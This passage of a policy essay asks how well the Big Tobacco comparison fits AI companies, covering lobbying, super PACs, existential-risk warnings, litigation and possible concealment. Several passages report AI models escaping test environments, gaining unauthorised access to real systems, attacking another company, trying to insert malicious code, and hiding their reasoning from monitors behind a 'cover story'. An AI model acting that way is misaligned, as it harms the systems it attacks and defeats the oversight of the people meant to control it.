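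Hochul's changes also don't prove capture. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a rule matching one group's preferences isn't enough to establish it. A governor might weaken a bill because of lobbying, or because she thinks two large states should have similar laws.

The super PACs have a more recent model than tobacco. Citation Needed describes Leading the Future as explicitly modelled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's network, with which it shares a strategist. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) explains that Fairshake built up a large fund, spent it against candidates who wanted rules the industry opposed, and supported allies in both parties. The threat of such spending may matter more than the votes it changes, because other legislators can see what happened to Bores.

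The threat looked weaker by November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge calculated late that month that the AI super PACs had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general election races, and observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular AI had become. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future then spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

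### Ordinary lobbying and the tobacco conspiracy

Companies in every large industry hire former officials, give money to politicians and warn that regulation will eliminate jobs or slow growth. The public has reason to object to some of these practices, whether or not tobacco companies used them too.

The tobacco companies stood out for acting together to deny a danger they knew about. In the AI industry, by contrast, OpenAI's president is funding one election-spending network and Anthropic's chief executive is funding its rival. This split is evidence against a single industry-wide front, but it doesn't rule out that one company has hidden what it knows, or that rivals cooperate on particular bills.

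Using the comparison loosely can blur this difference. Tim Kendall, once Facebook's director of monetization, told Congress in 2020, "We took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook." He was describing how Facebook had made its product addictive, but Jones and Sunderland present the quote as an admission that the company had copied tobacco's approach to politics. They also count congressional fellowships funded by Open Philanthropy as a channel for Big Tech's influence. Open Philanthropy is financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, but a founder's philanthropy is not the same as his former company's lobbying.

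The timing in one of their cases does suggest an industry responding to a political threat. Google's fund for journalism made 22 grants in Europe at the start of 2015, shortly before the EU brought antitrust charges and proposed a tax on digital platforms. It made 276 the following year, and the number collapsed after the disputes ended. This is only a correlation, and it concerns Google's older business.

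### Remedies taken from tobacco control

Critics mostly use the comparison to argue that AI companies should not be left to regulate themselves. Jones and Sunderland, of the political reform group Issue One, write that voluntary reform is "a fantasy" when companies use their wealth to subvert science and policymaking. They want legislators to use the tools that worked on earlier industries, including legislation and litigation. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) contrasts AI executives' statement that AI might cause human extinction with Congress's failure, as of early 2026, to regulate AI meaningfully.

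One attraction of suing an AI company, apart from damages, is that the case could force it to disclose internal files on what it knew about a harm, as the tobacco litigation did. But a lawsuit's similarity to the tobacco cases does not show that such files exist. A plaintiff who claims a chatbot injured a user also has to prove what caused that injury, regardless of how the company lobbied.

Birhane and colleagues favour limits on the AI industry's access to government. They take several proposals from the tobacco-control specialist Kelley Lee, who calls for separation between public and private interests, binding rules on how officials deal with industry, and protection for academic research. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty has a rule of this kind, requiring governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Birhane and colleagues concede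 that campaigns against tobacco, oil and drug companies have often failed to curb corporate power.

Keeping companies out altogether would be harder for AI than for tobacco, because AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own models, while a health ministry doesn't need a cigarette maker to explain what smoking does. Regulators could require AI companies to hand over that evidence and answer questions in public without letting them help draft the rules. Industry did help draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and critics cited by Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts grew weaker until the protections for human rights became optional.

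Several of the other proposals would make sense even if AI companies were nothing like tobacco companies. Birhane and colleagues also cite advice on policy capture from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, which recommends consulting widely, publishing information and holding officials to clear codes of conduct. That advice applies to any industry with a stake in the rules.

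## Is the comparison a poor fit when AI companies publicise the dangers themselves?

The most obvious objection to the comparison is that the heads of several AI companies have signed a statement that their product might wipe out humanity, whereas the cigarette companies jointly told the public in 1954 that theirs did not injure health. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in 2023, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it.

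In a *60 Minutes* interview in November 2025, Amodei said that AI companies that kept quiet about the dangers could end up like the cigarette companies, which knew their products were dangerous and didn't say so. This understates what the cigarette companies did, since they also denied the danger. Some critics call Anthropic's openness "safety theater". According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei replied that people can already verify some of what the company says, while the rest depends on the future.

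### What the companies have disclosed

In summer 2026, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Both developers paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) adds that Meta reported similar escapes, and that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. In one case, a model tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

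These reports are weaker evidence of candour than they seem. A company whose model has attacked another firm can't count on keeping the attack secret, and in the British case an outside tester documented the behaviour.

An Anthropic report from August is better evidence. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff were using heavily and that did noticeably better than earlier models on many internal tasks. Few outsiders would have known the model existed without the report.

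### Can a warning do the work of a denial?

Some critics reply that a company can use warnings to fend off regulation, as cigarette companies used doubt. Seth Baum suggested in 2018 that firms might voice concern to avoid regulation.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of AlgorithmWatch, a European group that scrutinises automated decisions, calls the AI companies' approach "radically different" from tobacco's. Cigarette makers asked for more evidence of a present harm, whereas AI executives direct attention to a future one. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and worrying about discrimination, disinformation and deepfakes. He argues that talk of the end of civilisation made those problems look small and implied that only the companies could control what they had made. That September the president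 of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement's wording and then praised the industry's voluntary rules, and she later pushed to water down the Act.

The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's theory but doesn't show that the warnings caused the weakening. Politicians had other reasons for it, including fear of falling behind the United States and China, and the EU did pass the Act. Kayser-Bril also has no evidence of a plan, and thinks executives probably just noticed that the story worked. The most awkward fact he raises for them is that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, and none of them observed it. They could answer that a company that stops alone only falls behind.

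Geoff Mulgan, a former British government adviser, starts from a contradiction in what the companies tell people. To raise money, they have to claim that AI will transform the world. But if it will, private companies are hardly the right people to be in charge of it. Mulgan (2026), in *The AI distraction machine*, lists seven moves they use to escape this problem:

1. *Distract*, by funding ethics centres and voluntary safety work in place of laws.
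2. *Amplify* existential risk in vague statements that crowd out present-day problems.
3. *Mystify*, by describing AI as something close to magic.
4. *Feint*, by calling for regulation in public and lobbying against it in private.
5. *Co-opt* governments by getting friendly people into key positions.
6. *Threaten* to take investment away from countries that resist.
7. *Block* any institution strong enough to challenge the companies.

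The fight over California's SB 1047 is some of the best evidence that the warnings are a feint. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that large parts of the industry fought the bill hard although its demands were modest. OpenAI opposed it a year after Altman signed the extinction statement. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that when AI companies warned of coming cyberattacks in an open letter in August 2026, Public Citizen accused them of hypocrisy for having blocked regulation.

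Mulgan is less convincing on distraction. One of his main examples is the British government's AI Safety Institute, which he says has had little real-world impact. But the institute, since renamed, documented the 19 unsanctioned actions. His case would be stronger if he criticised its powers. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* cites a *Financial Times* report that the institute did not get to examine Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

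Yew and Judge (2025) make a more careful argument in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, one that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They draw on legal scholar Tim Wu's study of how file-sharing networks got around copyright law. A company can use technology to stay outside an existing rule. For example, if it encrypts messages so that even its own staff can't read them, it avoids the expense of answering official requests for them. Yew and Judge add that a company can use technology to influence future rules. It develops safety tests, becomes the authority on what they mean and promises to act if a model fails them. Legislators may then conclude that the company can be left to govern itself.

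In his 2024 response to SB 1047, Amodei wrote that the immaturity of AI testing "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". This argument resembles the tobacco industry's call for more research, and Amodei made it while also warning about the danger.

However, Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail, whereas the tobacco companies' claims for "light" cigarettes were false. A test that detects dangerous models is worth having even if the company that owns it also cites it as a reason not to legislate, and a legislature can always make the test compulsory.

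In November 2025, just after Anthropic reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made nearly the opposite accusation. He wrote that people who wanted regulatory capture were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence (Rogelberg 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). Mulgan thinks companies issue warnings to prevent strict rules, while LeCun thinks they do it to obtain them, so they can't both be right about the same warning. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta was a leading publisher of open models.

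### Do the executives mean it?

Most leaders of the largest technology firms, with Musk as the main exception, have dismissed the idea that AI could cause human extinction, which suggests that warning about it is not the whole industry's strategy. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fear of an AI takeover was "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it "overhyped" in 2018. In 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, and Jensen Huang of the AI chipmaker Nvidia told the *New Yorker* that he had never worried about the technology.

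This is good evidence against an industry-wide plan. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic, because a young company that needs investors gains more than Amazon does from describing its technology as world-changing.

The worry is also older than the companies, though they may have found uses for it since. Altman wrote in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the race to superintelligence, recall in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* telling Altman and Musk at the time that starting OpenAI seemed likely to increase the danger.

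Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse executives of changing their message to suit the audience. Altman listed concerns for Congress in 2023 that included privacy, disinformation and economic effects, but not extinction. The omission was evasive, given that the extinction statement came out the same year. But it counts against the theory that he was using extinction to distract legislators, since he left it out when addressing them.

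The suspicion that AI companies publicise dangers to raise money is harder to dismiss. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei published a long essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage. Seventeen days later Anthropic raised $30 billion. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* calls the essay "a pitch deck too", because investors want to hear that a technology is the most consequential in history. The timing by itself proves little, as large AI companies raise money so often that almost anything they publish will come shortly before a funding round. Amodei's best-known earlier essay, from 2024, was about how much good AI could do, and it presumably appealed to investors too.

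The same article objected that Amodei's remedies were too modest for someone who believed his own warnings. In June he went further, proposing compulsory third-party testing and writing that "the government should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that pose unacceptable risks, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. President Trump's executive order that month had only encouraged companies to share their models with government testers. Anthropic also promised "substantial financial backing" for proposed laws on testing, according to Insurance Business's *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*.

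This is hard to describe as an attempt to avoid rules. It is also a change from 2024, when Amodei warned against legislating too early. But it doesn't rule out LeCun's suspicion, because a rich company can afford compulsory testing more easily than a small rival.

### An oil company that believes in climate change

Sincere executives can still act recklessly. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to imagine ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change. The company says it has listened to the environmentalists and will do everything they want once climate change becomes a real threat, but will keep selling oil until then. Alexander wrote that he felt this way about OpenAI's published plans for human-level AI. Unlike the real ExxonMobil, such a company admits the danger instead of manufacturing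 doubt about it, but carries on anyway.

Alexander found the promise more believable from OpenAI than from an oil company, because every additional bit of warming does harm, whereas AI might be fairly safe until it reaches some level of ability. He also gave the best arguments he could think of for pressing ahead. Safety researchers might learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. A careful company might need to build up a lead over careless ones so that it could later slow down without falling behind. A frightening but minor accident might prompt governments to act in time.

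He wasn't persuaded, because each advance, even a harmless chatbot, brings dangerous AI closer and leaves researchers less time to learn how to control it. Companies had not kept their leads for long. OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind, and within months others had language models comparable to OpenAI's. The plan also assumed that companies now racing each other would act responsibly when the stakes were highest. He wanted a firm commitment with a defined trigger, as if ExxonMobil had legally bound itself to change course when warming passed 1.5 degrees.

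OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Alexander's oil company had only promised to take this kind of step. Altman said the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities outstripped its safety work.

But OpenAI decided for itself when to slow down, and a company can revise its promises. Anthropic amended one of its core safety principles as competition grew, and Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, accused it of dropping a "veneer of safety". Amodei has acknowledged "an incredible amount of commercial pressure". The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* describes both companies releasing bigger models and filing to go public while they warned about the risks. Alexander's comparison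 seems to fit this conduct better than the tobacco comparison.

### Does it matter that the science is unsettled?

Another objection is that scientists had established that smoking kills, while experts still dispute AI's most serious risks. But the tobacco industry's campaign began before scientists reached a consensus, so the objection refutes only the claim that AI companies deny settled science.

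In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) argues that waiting for clear proof of harm would be a mistake in any case. A danger can exist long before anyone sees its effects. Researchers mostly test models in artificial conditions, which can't reproduce everything that happens once millions of people use them, and AI companies have become more secretive about their results. She quotes S. J. Green, who headed research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Green thought governments should do whatever was reasonable in the circumstances.

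Green had inside knowledge of the tactic, but "always" goes too far, since plenty of honest people ask for proof before they accept an expensive rule. How much proof is reasonable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Delay in acting on smoking led to a great many deaths, but governments could still act afterwards, which they might be unable to do after losing control of an advanced AI system.

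That argument has a weakness too, because people could use it against any technology that might conceivably end the world. It needs some independent reason to take the danger seriously, and there are more such reasons for AI now than there were in 2023. Models have since broken into real companies' systems without anyone asking them to, although extinction is still a prediction.

### Are the companies hiding what they know?

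The racketeering case against the tobacco companies rested on the gap between what they knew and what they told people. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described what might be a similar gap. More than two dozen sources told Mills that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and very hard to contain or control in tests. Some hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a "cover story". Staff were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

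OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company disputed the employees' account in its reply.

The private fears seem to be a stronger version of what AI company staff already say openly, rather than a contradiction of it. In September Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads work on making models do what people intend, wrote on X that development "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The same month a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said of AI company staff that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

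A company can be frank about a danger in general and still hide a particular test result. In August, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. If its own tests were already showing that those safeguards didn't work, the statement was misleading in much the way the tobacco companies' statements were, but not if the problems began with later models. Mills's sources described the situation in November, so they don't establish what the tests showed in August.

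Dated internal records would help show whether the comparison fits. Lawsuits could bring some to light, and Stan (2026) reports in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that Florida has sued OpenAI. Courts have also refused to give chatbots the immunity that protects websites from liability for their users' posts.

### What would count against each accusation?

Casper and colleagues applied the tobacco comparison to people who play down AI's risks by demanding more evidence, but other critics apply it to exaggeration. In *We've been here before!*, Guest (2026) likens AI companies to tobacco companies because she believes they knowingly mislead people to sell their products, and she points to old myths about intelligent machines. Hiscott, who also compares the two industries, mentions the cynical view that AI leaders overstate the risks so that regulators will depend on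 them.

Each of these accusations could be true of some company. But if denying a danger, warning about it, opposing a law and asking for one all count as tobacco tactics, no AI company could show that it wasn't using them. The table lists possible evidence for and against each version.

| Accusation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The company plays risks down to delay rules | It goes on calling the evidence too weak after its own tests have found the danger | It says in advance what evidence would change its mind, and supports the rule when that evidence arrives |
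| It warns of future catastrophe to avoid rules | It lobbies privately against the kind of law it asks for in public | It backs a specific binding law to the end, along with rules on present harms |
| It exaggerates to attract investors or hurt rivals | Its private estimates of the danger are lower than its public ones, or its proposed rules spare its own products | It gives the same warning in private, and accepts rules that cost it more than its rivals |
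| It conceals what it knows | Its test results contradict what it was telling the public or regulators at the time | Outside inspectors with full access find that its published results match its internal ones |

The same act can be evidence against one accusation but not another. For example, Amodei's call for compulsory testing is evidence that he isn't trying to avoid rules, but it has no bearing on whether Anthropic has published everything it has found in its own tests.
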